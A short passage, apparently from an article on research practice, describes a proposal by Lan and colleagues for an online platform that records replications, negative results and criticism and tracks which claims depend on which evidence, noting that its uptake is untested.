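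Lan and colleagues also propose an online platform for replications, negative results and criticism that don't fit into papers. It would record which claims depend on which evidence, so that a correction to one result reaches everything built on it. This could help with pilots in particular, because corrections to them often appear only in comments, as happened with the distillation study. Lan and colleagues have not yet tested whether researchers would use the platform, which it depends on.
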